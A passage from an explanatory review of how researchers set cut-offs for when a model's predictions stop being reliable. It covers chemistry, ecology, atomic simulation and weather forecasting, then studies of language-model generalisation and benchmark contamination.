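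Part of this relationship could come from the TM-score itself, which Ludaic and Elofsson used to measure both accuracy and similarity to the training data. They found that it underrates predictions of short RNAs, so a short RNA may get a low value for both. But AlphaFold 3 also did worse on the hard chains by all three of the other accuracy measures. One of these, which checks distances between nearby atoms, fell from 0.693 to 0.553.

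For RNA bound to proteins or to other RNA, Ludaic and Elofsson moved the boundary to 0.7. AlphaFold 3's score for the contact surfaces was about twice as high on the easy complexes (0.417 against 0.215), but its TM-score was slightly lower on them (0.415 against 0.470). Whether the boundary separates easy cases from hard ones therefore depends on what the user needs the model to predict accurately.

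In the benchmark, accuracy also rose with alignment depth for all the methods that use alignments, especially for AlphaFold 3 and NuFold, but the substantial gains came mainly at very high depths. RNA predictors therefore don't seem to level off at about 100 sequences, as AlphaFold 2 does.

### Drug chemistry

When chemists predict a molecule's properties from its structure, they expect the model to be reliable within a range of molecules called its applicability domain. One way to define this domain is to compare a molecule with its nearest training molecules, using either fingerprint similarity or the distance between descriptors, which are numbers such as molecular weight. Khurshid, Loganathan and Duvinage (2024), in *Comparative Evaluation of Applicability Domain Definition Methods for Regression Models*, describe several versions, including the average distance to the five nearest training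 cases. They note that users can set the threshold by hand and that these measures track accuracy only on average, so a prediction inside the domain may be less accurate than one outside it.

The other traditional measure is leverage, the distance of a molecule from the centre of the training data, adjusted for how widely the data spread in each direction:

$$h = x^{T}(X^{T}X)^{-1}x$$

Here $X$ is a table with one row for each training molecule and one column for each descriptor, usually with an extra column of ones for the model's constant term. The new molecule's values, in the same order, form $x$. The customary cut-off is

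$$h^{*} = \frac{3p}{n}$$

where $p$ is the number of columns and $n$ the number of training molecules. The average leverage of the training molecules is always $p/n$, so the rule flags any molecule at more than three times the average. With four descriptors, a constant and 100 molecules, the cut-off is 0.15.

This number describes the spread of the data and isn't directly related to error. In an ordinary linear model with measurement noise $\sigma$, the typical error of a new prediction is $\sigma\sqrt{1+h}$ if the linear relationship holds everywhere. At a leverage of 0.15, this is only 7% above the noise. The main risk is that the relationship changes outside the range of the training data, which leverage can't detect.

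Leverage also misses gaps in the middle of the data. Suppose half of 100 training molecules have a descriptor value of −1 and the other half have +1. Each has a leverage of 0.02, and the cut-off is 0.06. A molecule with a value of 0 resembles none of them, but its leverage is only 0.01 because it sits at the centre. The rule would accept it as more typical than any training molecule, whereas a nearest-neighbour measure would reveal the gap.

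Khurshid and colleagues compared eight measures of the applicability domain on seven kinds of model. The best measure was how much a neural network's output varied over repeated runs as its settings changed randomly. This measures the model's uncertainty rather than distance from the training data. The five datasets cover subjects such as house prices and red wine, so the ranking may not hold for drug molecules.

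A cut-off can instead be based on measured error. *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models* (2024) sorts held-out cases into bins by their dissimilarity to the training data and calculates the prediction error in each bin. In one example, all three bins with dissimilarity above 0.85 had errors over the chosen limit and the rest were under it, so 0.85 became the cut-off. In 16 of 20 tests, a cut-off separated acceptable from unacceptable bins perfectly or nearly perfectly. But each test was scored using the best available cut-off, which is easier to find once the errors are known. The 0.85 cut-off is specific to one model and dataset, and anyone using the method must repeat it for a new model.

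### Environmental maps

Ecologists often measure something, such as the number of plant species, at some sites and train a model to predict it everywhere else from climate and satellite data. The sites rarely cover every environment. One global map of soil worms includes predictions for central Africa and north-east Asia, although none of its training data came from either region.

Meyer and Pebesma (2021), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, proposed marking a model's area of applicability, the part of the map where its measured accuracy should hold on average. Their dissimilarity index compares the predictor values at a new location $k$ with those at the most similar training site:

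$$\text{DI}_k = \frac{1}{\bar d}\,\min_i \sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2\left(\frac{x_{k,j}-x_{i,j}}{\sigma_j}\right)^2}$$

Dividing by $\sigma_j$, the standard deviation of predictor $j$ in the training data, puts degrees and millimetres on a common scale. The weight $w_j$ is the predictor's importance in the trained model, and $\bar d$ is the average distance between all pairs of training sites. An index of 0 means that some training site has identical predictor values, and 1 means that the distance to the nearest training site equals $\bar d$.

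Meyer and Pebesma derive the cut-off from cross-validation, in which developers divide the training data into parts called folds and test the model on each fold after training it on the others. Each training site gets an index, measured to the nearest site in a different fold. They discard as outliers any values that exceed the 75th percentile by more than 1.5 times the interquartile range (the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles), and use the largest remaining value as the cut-off.

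Suppose a model predicts the number of plant species from temperature, with an importance of 3, and rainfall, with an importance of 2. The standard deviations are 4 °C and 200 mm, and the average distance between training sites is 4.5. A new location has 18 °C and 1,000 mm of rain. The most similar training site has 14 °C and 600 mm.

1. The temperature difference is 4 °C, or 1 standard deviation. Multiplied by 3, it gives 3.
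2. The rainfall difference is 400 mm, or 2 standard deviations. Multiplied by 2, it gives 4.
3. The distance is $\sqrt{3^2+4^2} = 5$, and the index is $5/4.5 = 1.11$.
4. Among the training sites, the 25th percentile of the index is 0.20 and the 75th is 0.40, so the interquartile range is 0.20. Any value above $0.40 + 1.5 \times 0.20 = 0.70$ is an outlier.
5. One isolated mountain site has an index of 1.20, so it drops out. The largest remaining value is 0.68, which becomes the cut-off.
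6. Since 1.11 is more than 0.68, the new location is outside the area of applicability.

Without the outlier rule, the single mountain site would have raised the cut-off to 1.20 and brought the new location inside.

The rule uses no prediction errors, but Meyer and Pebesma checked it against them in 972 simulations, where they knew the true value at every point on a map of Europe. On average, the error inside the area matched the cross-validation error, and the error outside was much higher. In one simulation with a cut-off of 0.64, cross-validation gave an error of 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the true error was 0.07 inside the area and 0.44 outside. In a preprint describing an earlier version of the method, Meyer and Pebesma (2020) used such comparisons to set the cut-off. They tried six percentiles of the training sites' index and chose the 95th because it made the cross-validation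 error and the true error inside the area agree best.

The cut-off depends on how developers choose the folds. In another simulation, where the training sites were clustered, random folds put neighbouring sites in both the training and test data. This gave a low estimated error of 0.019 and a small area of applicability. Holding out whole clusters gave an estimated error of 0.036 and a much larger area. The true errors inside the two areas were somewhat higher, at 0.022 and 0.046. The same map can therefore have several valid boundaries, each with its own expected error.

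Later work has supported the boundary on average but found that errors vary widely within it. Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues (2025), in *Estimation of local training data point densities*, kept the cut-off but counted the training sites within it, instead of measuring only the distance to the nearest. Across simulated maps, the count explained 74% of the variation in true error with randomly placed sites and 71% with clustered ones, compared with 57% and 40% for the dissimilarity index. Locations inside the boundary with only a few similar training sites often had errors above the cross-validation estimate. On a map of South American plant diversity, parts of the western Amazon had a low dissimilarity index but few similar training sites.

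These simulations favour any measure of coverage, because climate fully determined the simulated values and the errors came largely from gaps in the training data. In a real survey, the model may lack an important predictor, and more sites with a similar climate won't fix that.

Researchers still use the outlier rule and recalculate the cut-off for each model. *Geospatial embeddings detect old-growth forests but buffered spatial validation narrows their advantage* (2026) applies the rule to find where in the Carpathians a forest model can work outside its study area. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) ranks locations by their average distance to the five nearest training points, but uses Meyer and Pebesma's index and cut-off to draw the boundary.

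### Atomic simulation

Physicists simulate materials by calculating the force on every atom, moving the atoms a tiny step, and repeating this thousands of times. Quantum-mechanical calculations give accurate forces but are slow, so researchers train a faster model on a limited number of them. If the atoms drift into an arrangement unlike the training data, the model may predict the wrong forces, which then push the atoms even further from that data. Researchers therefore need a warning while the simulation is running.

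Novikov, Gubaev and colleagues (2020), in *The MLIP package*, describe one for a type of model called a moment tensor potential. In its simplest form, the model describes an arrangement by $m$ numbers, $b_1$ to $b_m$, and predicts its energy as a weighted sum of them. A program selects the $m$ training arrangements that differ most from one another, in the sense that the matrix $A$ of their numbers has the largest possible determinant. For a new arrangement, it then calculates

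$$(c_1,\ldots,c_m) = (b_1,\ldots,b_m)\,A^{-1}, \qquad \gamma = \max_j |c_j|$$

and $\gamma$ is the extrapolation grade.

If the selected arrangements are the whole training set, the predicted energy is $c_1E_1 + \dots + c_mE_m$, where the $E_j$ are their known energies. With two training arrangements and coefficients of 0.6 and 0.4, the prediction is a mixture of the two known energies and the grade is 0.6. With coefficients of −2 and 3, the prediction is $3E_2 - 2E_1$, which triples any error in $E_2$, and the grade is 3. A grade above 1 counts as extrapolation, a boundary that follows from the algebra.

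The working cut-offs are looser and come from experience. Novikov and colleagues typically save an arrangement for new quantum calculations when its grade exceeds about 2, and stop the simulation at about 10. Between those grades, errors may be significantly higher, but the simulation remains reliable. They write that saving cut-offs from 1.1 to 5 and stopping cut-offs from 3 to 20 seem to work for every atomic system tried so far, though they advise users to run their own tests. These ranges are wide, so the agreement between systems is only approximate.

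In their aluminium example, they began with 10 training arrangements and planned a run of 10,000 steps. The simulation saved any arrangement with a grade above 3 and stopped if the grade reached 10. The first run stopped almost at once. Each time a run stopped, they added the saved arrangements to the training data, retrained the model and started again. The 58th run was the first to finish, by which time they had added 225 arrangements. The model's error on separate test arrangements had fallen only from 13.5% to 12%, and most of the remaining error came from noise in the quantum calculations. Average test error would barely have distinguished the first model, which couldn't complete a run, from the last, which could.

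Researchers have applied the cut-offs to other problems with little change. *Active learning strategies for atomic cluster expansion models* (2022) applies the boundary of 1 to a different family of models. *Accelerating global search of adsorbate molecule position using machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2024) uses 2.1 for saving and 10 for stopping. The cut-offs can be reused partly because the grade has no units and adjusts to each training set. Multiplying one of the $b$ values by a constant throughout leaves the grade unchanged. But *AutoPot* (2026), which treats grades of 2 to 10 as "still reliable extrapolation", warns that the grade isn't necessarily a good measure of the true error. A user who needs forces within a given tolerance still has to measure the error separately.

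### Record-breaking weather

AI weather models learn from decades of past weather, so a natural limit for them is the most extreme value in those data. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, *Science Advances*, 2026) compares how the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi perform beyond that limit with how HRES, the physics-based model of the European weather centre ECMWF, performs there.

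They divided the world's land, apart from Antarctica, into a grid. For each cell and calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind between 1979 and 2017, and they counted any more extreme value in the test year as a record. The year 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, though the same event often set records in neighbouring cells.

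Across all weather in 2020, the AI models were generally more accurate than HRES, except for Pangu-Weather on temperature. For record-breaking weather, HRES was more accurate at almost all forecast lengths, with its largest lead at a few days or less. The AI models' errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record. They underpredicted the heat in hot records and the cold in cold ones, as if softly capped near the old extreme. Tests on 2018 showed the same pattern.

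Selecting cases by what happened can favour a model that predicts extremes too often, because its false alarms are not counted. Zhang and colleagues therefore also compared how well the models separated records from other weather, counting both false alarms and misses, and HRES still did better. It also did better on cases where both HRES and a version of GraphCast had forecast a record.

Later analyses dispute what this implies about learned models. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) measures potential accuracy, which excludes errors that a statistical correction could remove. GraphCast beat HRES on this measure for every variable, type of record and forecast length in the study. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) concludes that the forecasts contain similar amounts of information and that the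 rankings differ mainly because each metric penalises different miscalibrations.

A cap could arise without any failure to extrapolate. Suppose the local record is 40 °C, and tomorrow has a 30% chance of reaching 42 °C and a 70% chance of reaching 36 °C. A model that minimises its average squared error should forecast the mean, 37.8 °C. If the temperature reaches 42 °C, the forecast will be 4.2 degrees too low, even though the model's probabilities were exactly right. This kind of error tends to be larger when the new record is higher.

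A model that forecasts a range of outcomes with their probabilities avoids this averaging. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) found that such models beat ECMWF's physics-based set of forecasts on record heat and missed far fewer records. Zhang and colleagues had expected them to forecast records poorly too, since they learn from the same past weather. The heat results are evidence against treating the old record as a general limit for AI forecasts, though they don't cover cold or wind.

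For the single-value models, the old record is also a poor cut-off in practice. A forecaster has to apply it to the prediction, days before the weather arrives, and these models predict too few records. In the example above, the forecast of 37.8 °C is below the old record, so a rule that flags forecasts above 40 °C would miss it.

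## What happens when a language model's training data are fully known?

Developers of large language models rarely publish their training text, so when a model solves a problem, outsiders often can't tell whether the same problem was in that text. Some researchers avoid this difficulty by training models from scratch on artificial tasks. They generate every training example themselves, so they know exactly which combinations, lengths and wordings the training data contain, and they can choose how far the test cases lie from those data. However, these tasks are much simpler than ordinary language.

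### Two operations on strings of letters

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) built DataAlchemy, a setting in which a language model's training data are fully known. They used it to study chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer.

Each problem gives the model a string of letters and one or more operations to apply in order. Rotation replaces every letter with the one 13 places further on in the alphabet, starting again at A after Z. A shift moves the first letter to the end. The model has to write the string it gets after the first operation, then the final answer. For APPLE, the four possible pairs of operations give:

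| Operations | After the first | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rotate, shift | NCCYR | CCYRN |
| Shift, rotate | PPLEA | CCYRN |
| Rotate, rotate | NCCYR | APPLE |
| Shift, shift | PPLEA | PLEAP |

Zhao and colleagues trained models on some of these pairs and tested them on others. They counted an output as an exact match only if both the intermediate string and the answer were right. The models scored 100% on pairs they had trained on. When they were trained on three of the pairs and tested on the fourth, they scored 0.01%, although both operations had appeared in training.

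Even the reported 0.01% accuracy seems to be luck. Rotation and shift both turn ANAN into NANA, so a model that applies the wrong operation still gets the right answer. The two operations give the same result for 26 of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings, or 0.006%, which rounds to 0.01%.

The models scored 0% when the test included an operation missing from the training data. This result is less informative, because nothing in the training data showed what that operation does.

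### Right steps, wrong answers

Zhao and colleagues scored the steps and the answers separately on the missing fourth pair, and found that the steps were right 100% of the time and the answers 0.01% of the time. With two operations there is only one intermediate string, so the models did the first operation correctly and almost always got the second one wrong.

The training data suggest why. If they contain every pair except rotate–rotate, a rotation in first place is always followed by a shift. Given APPLE and the new pair, a model that has learned this pattern correctly writes NCCYR, but then shifts it to CCYRN instead of rotating it back to APPLE. Zhao and colleagues likewise conclude that the models copied the most similar pair from training. In one of their examples, a model trained only on rotate–shift had to rotate HUSP twice. It correctly wrote UHFC, then shifted it to HFCU.

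Conversely, models trained only on rotate–shift and tested on shift–rotate always got the intermediate string wrong but the answer right, because the two orders lead to the same answer. An evaluator who scored only answers would have reported perfect performance on a new combination. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) warns that benchmark design may explain many of the published successes of models that answer directly, without writing steps. As a check, Zhao and colleagues added an operation that reverses the string. The order of reversing and shifting changes the answer, and models trained on one order scored 0% on the other for both steps and answers.

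A little fine-tuning, or further training on new examples, repaired the failure on new pairs. Accuracy on a missing pair recovered quickly once that pair made up about 15 in every 100,000 fine-tuning examples. Zhao and colleagues consider this a patch that slightly widens the range of inputs covered by training. But so few examples can't have supplied the answers for most strings, so the model must have learned something about the new pair that applied to other strings too. A score near zero can therefore mean that the model lacks only a small part of what it needs for the task.

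Exact match fell to 0% when the test strings used letters that were absent from the training strings, and when they used familiar letters in a new order. The failures on new letters were harder to fix. Fine-tuning helped with new orders if its examples were close to the test strings, but did little once the examples differed from the test strings by three edits.

### Changes in length and format

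Models trained only on four-letter strings scored 100% on strings of four letters and 0% on strings of two, three, five and six. When asked to rotate and shift the five-letter string IGLLQ, one model output the four-letter string TYYV instead of TYYDV. Every answer in its training data had four letters, so the data fit both the rule "output as many letters as the input" and the rule "output four letters".

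Zhao and colleagues found that padding each training example with blanks to a fixed length didn't help the model handle other lengths, but joining examples and cutting them into segments did, because the training text then included a range of lengths. Similarly, models trained on problems that all had the same number of operations did well on that number and failed on others.

The format tests altered prompts by inserting, deleting or replacing symbols. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of altered symbols grew, and insertions did the most harm. Changes to the letters and operations reduced accuracy more than changes to the rest of the prompt. Part of this drop may not come from the unfamiliar format, since replacing a letter with noise removes information that any solver would need.

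These patterns held for models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned two existing language models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, which have about 8 and 14 billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, both had answered the letter problems at random.

| Test after fine-tuning | LLaMA3-8B exact match | Qwen3-14B exact match |
|---|---|---|
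| Familiar pairs | 100% | 100% |
| New pair of familiar operations | 8.52% | 0.01% |
| One operation, after training on two | 0% | 0% |
| Three operations, after training on two | 0% | 0.26% |
| 5% noise in the prompt | 32.30% | 9.96% |
| 30% noise in the prompt | 1.09% | 0.22% |

Larger models therefore fail in the same way when given the same narrow training. But the fine-tuning used about 3 million examples of one kind of puzzle (24,000 steps of 128 examples), which may have overridden more flexible behaviour the models had before. So the table is weak evidence about how they handle new problems without such training.

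Goedecke objects in a blog post that the study's letter puzzles are computation rather than reasoning, because they never require the model to choose between options or abandon a wrong approach, and that the model is too small to represent large reasoning models. The results for the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models partly address the objection about size, but not the one about reasoning. They also leave open what happens when the training tasks are more varied.

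### More varied training data

A different training set can give a very different result on new combinations. *Learning Composable Chains-of-Thought* (2025) trained language models on single skills and tested them on unseen combinations of three. On string problems, exact match was 61 to 87%, depending on the format of the training examples and on whether one model learned all the skills or separately trained models were merged. The tasks and models also differ from those in DataAlchemy, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered. The results do show that language models don't always fail on new combinations of familiar skills.

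Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, varied one kind of diversity while holding the rest of the setup fixed. They studied in-context learning, in which a model infers a rule from examples in its prompt without further training. Each rule has the form

$$y = w \cdot x$$

where $x$ is a list of ten numbers and $w$ is a direction in ten-dimensional space. The prompt contains up to 50 examples that follow the same $w$, and the model has to predict the last $y$.

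Each of twelve models trained on rules whose directions lay within a certain angle of a fixed line. The angle ranged from 15° to 180°, and at 180° the rules could point in any direction. Below about 120°, the models were accurate only for directions inside their training range. From about 120° upwards, the error was low for every direction, including those almost opposite to the fixed line, even though the training data at 120° contained no rule within 55° of them.

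The training range is wider than the angle suggests. In ten dimensions, about 94% of directions lie within 120° of a line, so the models were missing only 6%. In three dimensions, they were missing 25%, and the change still came at around 120°. It also came at about the same angle in models with two, three and ten layers, so neither the missing share nor the model's depth seems to set the threshold.

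Other features of the task did change the angle. It rose to about 135° when the examples contained noise. For a more complicated, nonlinear rule it was about 60° or 135°, depending on how Goddard and colleagues drew the rule's parameters. Across 480 models trained on between 4 and 2,048 rules, those with too few rules memorised them and failed even on new rules inside the training range, while those with many rules from a narrow range succeeded only within that range.

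Narrow training also helped when the prompt contained few examples. The specialised models then beat ordinary least squares, the standard method for fitting such rules, on the directions they were trained for. Relying on a regularity that helps with familiar cases can make a model worse on unfamiliar ones.

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, looked for this difference inside models. Their models had to complete patterns in which the third word repeats either the first or the second. For example, "cup tree cup, fish lamp …" is completed by "fish", the first word of its group.

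To test whether a model represents a pattern separately from the words, researchers recorded its average internal activity on examples of each of two patterns. They then added the difference between the averages to the model's activity as it processed a new example. If the model represents the pattern separately, this should make it give the answer for the other pattern. The flip rate is the share of trials in which it does.

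| Words in the vocabulary | Number of patterns | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 0% |
| 100 | 2 | 5% |
| 100 | 10 | 95% |
| 500 or more | 2 | Close to 100% |

An ordinary test would have missed some of these differences. With 100 words and two patterns, the models solved new examples from the training distribution despite their low flip rate. Li and Webb then trained models on data in which each word always played the same role in the pattern, and swapped the roles at test time. Only the models with a large vocabulary still succeeded. The same happened in a simpler kind of network without attention, the mechanism that lets language models relate words to one another, so variety in the data mattered more than attention. Training time also mattered, since models with small vocabularies eventually developed high flip rates when training continued long after they had become accurate.

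In *Facts in Stats*, Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) trained language models on 100 artificial facts using 10 sentence templates. Each fact appeared in between 10% and 90% of the templates, and the test used a template in which that fact had not appeared. When facts appeared in very few templates, some models never learned to recall them in new ones, however long the training. When facts appeared in many templates, the models learned them more slowly, so an intermediate level of variety worked best for short training runs. The effect also depended on how the templates differed. In some setups, low variety impaired the models' learning of the sentence patterns as well as their recall of facts.

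*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports that image models' accuracy dropped by 27 to 95% when they were tested on new combinations of familiar concepts. Adding more examples of the combinations already in the training set was not enough to fix this, but adding new combinations helped.

### Longer and reworded problems

Zhao and colleagues used supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own solutions and a program rewards the good ones. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning extends the range of problems a model can solve in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They first trained a 100-million-parameter model on arithmetic word problems with 2 to 10 operations, then used reinforcement learning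 to train it on problems of various lengths.

The main score, pass@128, is the share of problems for which at least one of 128 attempts gets every step and the answer right. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, just beyond the original range, raised pass@128 on longer problems by up to 42%, with gains extending to problems with 15 to 20 operations. On problems inside the original range, it made the first attempt more reliable but did not raise pass@128. The practice problems have to be hard enough to teach the model something new, but easy enough that it sometimes succeeds and earns a reward.

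They also reworded the problems, for example from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school, without changing the arithmetic. Half of the reinforcement learning used the new setting. The model failed to learn the new setting if it had made up 0% or 0.1% of the original training data. With 1%, all of it simple two-operation problems, the model learned to solve problems with up to 20 operations in that setting, and pass@128 rose by up to 60%. This share is much larger than the 0.00015 (0.015%) in DataAlchemy, but the two figures refer to different stages of training. One per cent of the original 10 billion tokens would still be a lot of text, about 100 million tokens.

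*Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (Mordig, Opedal and colleagues, 2026) applied reinforcement learning to existing language models. The models' original training text is unknown, but the researchers generated the new problems and controlled their difficulty. They trained the models on word problems with one to five reasoning steps and tested them on problems with up to 18.

| Model | Training | 5 steps | 6 steps | 10 steps | 11 or more |
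|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3.2-1B | Before | 39% | 16% | 5% | 3% |
| LLaMA3.2-1B | After | 90% | 87% | 60% | 27% |
| LLaMA3.2-3B | Before | 75% | 70% | 62% | 44% |
| LLaMA3.2-3B | After | 98% | 98% | 94% | 87% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Before | 66% | 59% | 33% | 20% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | After | 80% | 81% | 53% | 28% |

None of these models collapsed at six steps, one beyond the training range, whereas the fine-tuned models in DataAlchemy scored almost zero with one extra operation. This could be because Mordig and colleagues trained on five lengths instead of one, and because their models could already solve some of the longer problems. The training method also matters. On some of their datasets, supervised fine-tuning lowered accuracy on harder problems below its starting point, while reinforcement learning generally raised it. Presenting the easy problems first made no consistent difference.

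The limit can move if the model reads less at each step, even with the same examples and supervised training. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of a small model to evaluate expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of each result. The correct steps here are 4, then 6 (from 16), then 7. One version reads everything written so far, as in an ordinary chain of thought. The recursive version opens a separate workspace for each part of the expression and passes only the result back. The training solutions were up to 595 tokens long.

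| Length relative to the training limit | Ordinary chain of thought | Recursive version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 times | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 times | 79.0% | 99.3% |
| 1.5 to 2 times | 14.2% | 99.6% |
| More than 5 times | 9.7% | 76.4% |

The recursive version handles a long problem mostly as a series of short problems like those in its training data. Its accuracy fell markedly only at the greatest lengths, where some of the parts were longer than any in training. Total length was therefore a poor measure of the recursive version's distance from its training data, though it was a good measure for the other version.

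Yang and colleagues also planted false clues in the training data. In one experiment, a number early in the written solution always matched the final answer. The ordinary version's accuracy fell from 100% on familiar problems to 7.0% when the match no longer held, and it copied the planted number 92.7% of the time. The recursive version, which could not access the number from its current workspace, scored 87.3%.

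### From small models to large ones

Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is sophisticated pattern matching limited by the training data. They also state a general bound on error under distribution shift. Their experiments support the conclusion for models trained on a handful of combinations, often at a single length. The studies of diversity show why the result can't be assumed to hold for large language models. Models trained on few words or a narrow range of rules failed in similar ways, but the failures shrank or disappeared when the researchers widened the training data, and a large language model trains on far more kinds of task than any of these small models.

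Size alone is a weaker reason to expect different behaviour. Larger models in DataAlchemy learned familiar problems faster but failed on the same new ones, and extra layers did not lower the 120° threshold. But these experiments enlarged the model while keeping the task simple. Developers increase size and variety together, and these experiments can't show how the two interact.

Variety may also help less with some kinds of novelty than with others. The directions that Goddard and colleagues tested form a closed space, most of which the training rules already covered, but sentence length and depth have no upper limit. *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* (2026) argues that for some tasks with unlimited depth, a standard language model that answers in a fixed amount of computation must fail beyond some boundary. More training examples push the boundary outwards without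 removing it. As evidence, the paper cites an earlier experiment in which the model T5 learned to analyse nested phrases only to the depth covered by the added examples. The argument doesn't predict where the boundary lies, and a boundary far beyond the problems people pose would do little harm.

The experiments with planted clues and fixed word roles carry over more directly to large models, because the difficulty they expose doesn't depend on size. A test made of familiar cases can't reveal such a shortcut, just as it couldn't reveal that the roadside detector had learned a texture. Researchers can find the shortcut by breaking the link between the clue and the answer, as Yang and colleagues did by changing the planted number. They can list the links in a small artificial task because they wrote the data, but with a large commercial model they have to guess which links the training text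 contained, or test the model on newly written problems and infer afterwards how far those problems were from the training data.

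## Can the shift be measured when the training text is vast or secret?

Meta trained some versions of Llama 4 on 30 trillion tokens, a figure cited in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026). At 300 tokens a minute, a person would need about 190,000 years to read that much. Outsiders usually can't see the training text, so they have to infer from indirect signs how unfamiliar a problem is to the model. A few developers publish their training text, which lets researchers check some of these inferences.

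### Searching for the same words

Olmo is a family of language models with public training data. *OLMoTrace* (2025) presents a program that takes a response from Olmo and finds, within seconds, which of its passages occur word for word in several trillion tokens of training text. The program uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the text, sorted by the words that follow. All copies of a phrase sit next to each other in this list, so the program can find them by repeatedly halving the section left to search, which takes about 40 halvings for a trillion positions.

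The program reports maximal matching spans. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, defines these as runs of tokens that occur word for word in the training data, don't start or end partway through a word, have no full stops or line breaks except at their ends, and aren't part of a longer run that also qualifies. Suppose the training data contain "the committee will meet on Tuesday" but not "the committee will meet on Friday". If the model writes the Friday version, the span is "the committee will meet on".

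A match proves that the words were in the training data, but the lack of a match is much weaker evidence that their source was absent. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. Each new name breaks a long match into short pieces that many documents share. OLMoTrace did better than another search method on excerpts of 7 tokens, which rarely contain a renamed variable. On excerpts longer than 15 tokens, its score for ranking the true source near the top was 29.7 to 45.3 points lower than the other method's.

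Developers face the same problem when they try to remove test questions from training data. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that deleting exact copies can leave behind paraphrases, fragments of solutions, online discussions and artificial examples derived from the questions.

### Searching for the same problem

Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's training data for these less obvious copies. They call a training example a semantic duplicate of a test problem if learning to solve the example is enough to solve the problem. In one pair, the test problem is to write a program that flattens a nested list, and the training example is a differently written program that does the same.

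They computed embeddings for a random 1% of the pretraining text and for all the post-training data, the examples that turn a text predictor into an assistant. For each test problem, they drew candidates from the 0.1% of texts with the most similar embeddings, taking 100 from each of five datasets. One language model judged whether each candidate was a duplicate, and a stronger model checked the pairs the first had flagged. For two of the four benchmarks, they only needed to read the closest matches by hand.

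| Benchmark | Task | Found in Olmo 3's training data |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP | Short Python programs | Semantic duplicates of every problem |
| CodeForces | Programming contests | Semantic duplicates of 76% of problems |
| ZebraLogic | Logic puzzles | Exact copies of at least 49.5% of problems |
| MuSR | Reasoning about short stories | No duplicates |

Olmo's developers have since fixed the ZebraLogic error. The CodeForces figure is less certain than the MBPP one. In a hand-checked sample, the first judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the pairs that weren't duplicates. If it erred independently at that rate, 99.7% of problems would get at least one false match from 100 candidates, so the CodeForces result depends heavily on the second check. Errors can't explain the MBPP result, because about 40% of its candidates were duplicates. But the search covered only a small part of the pretraining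 text, and the rest probably contains more duplicates.

The usual filters would have missed nearly all of these pairs. A filter that looks for shared runs of 13 tokens, which OpenAI used for GPT-3, removed 6.1% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.1% of the MBPP pairs. All the filters in the comparison together removed 10.9% and 0.6%, respectively.

Spiesberger and colleagues then tested how much these duplicates matter. They fine-tuned three models on 10,000 examples that included four reworded versions of each of 125 MuSR problems. They based the number of versions per problem on what they had found for MBPP. Even on the other 125 MuSR problems, which had no duplicates in the data, these models were 9.9 to 11.4 percentage points more accurate than models fine-tuned without duplicates. For Olmo 3, more than half of this gap came from the comparison model getting worse during training. The duplicates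 also made up 5% of the examples, because they covered half the benchmark at once.

Training a model on reworded versions of some benchmark problems can improve its accuracy on other problems in the same benchmark. When Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on the non-duplicate texts whose embeddings were closest to those of MuSR problems, accuracy barely changed, going from 66.0% to 68.6% with one dataset and 65.3% with another. Fine-tuning on reworded duplicates of half the problems raised it to about 86% or more on both halves.

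Training on reworded MBPP problems also raised accuracy on HumanEval, another programming benchmark, from 55.3% to 67.0%. Training on MuSR duplicates didn't help with a separate set of detective puzzles, but Olmo 3 scored close to chance on those, so they were a poor test of whether the skill had transferred.

### Changing known problems

When the training text is secret, researchers can take a problem that was probably in it and change the details. If the model memorised the original, its accuracy should fall. The best-known example, GSM-Symbolic (2024), turned 100 school maths problems from the public collection GSM8K into templates and filled in new names and numbers to make 50 versions of each. It tested 25 language models, found consistently lower accuracy on the new versions, and concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning.

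Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of those models. A score of 80% on 100 problems has a margin of error of about 8 points, so a drop of a few points may be chance. Using a statistical model that let problems differ in difficulty, they found a significant change for only 8 of the 20. They then tried four other formats for the worked examples in the prompt, and for five of those eight models the change disappeared under all four. The new versions of the problems also contained larger numbers than the originals, and accounting for this removed the change in half of the remaining cases.

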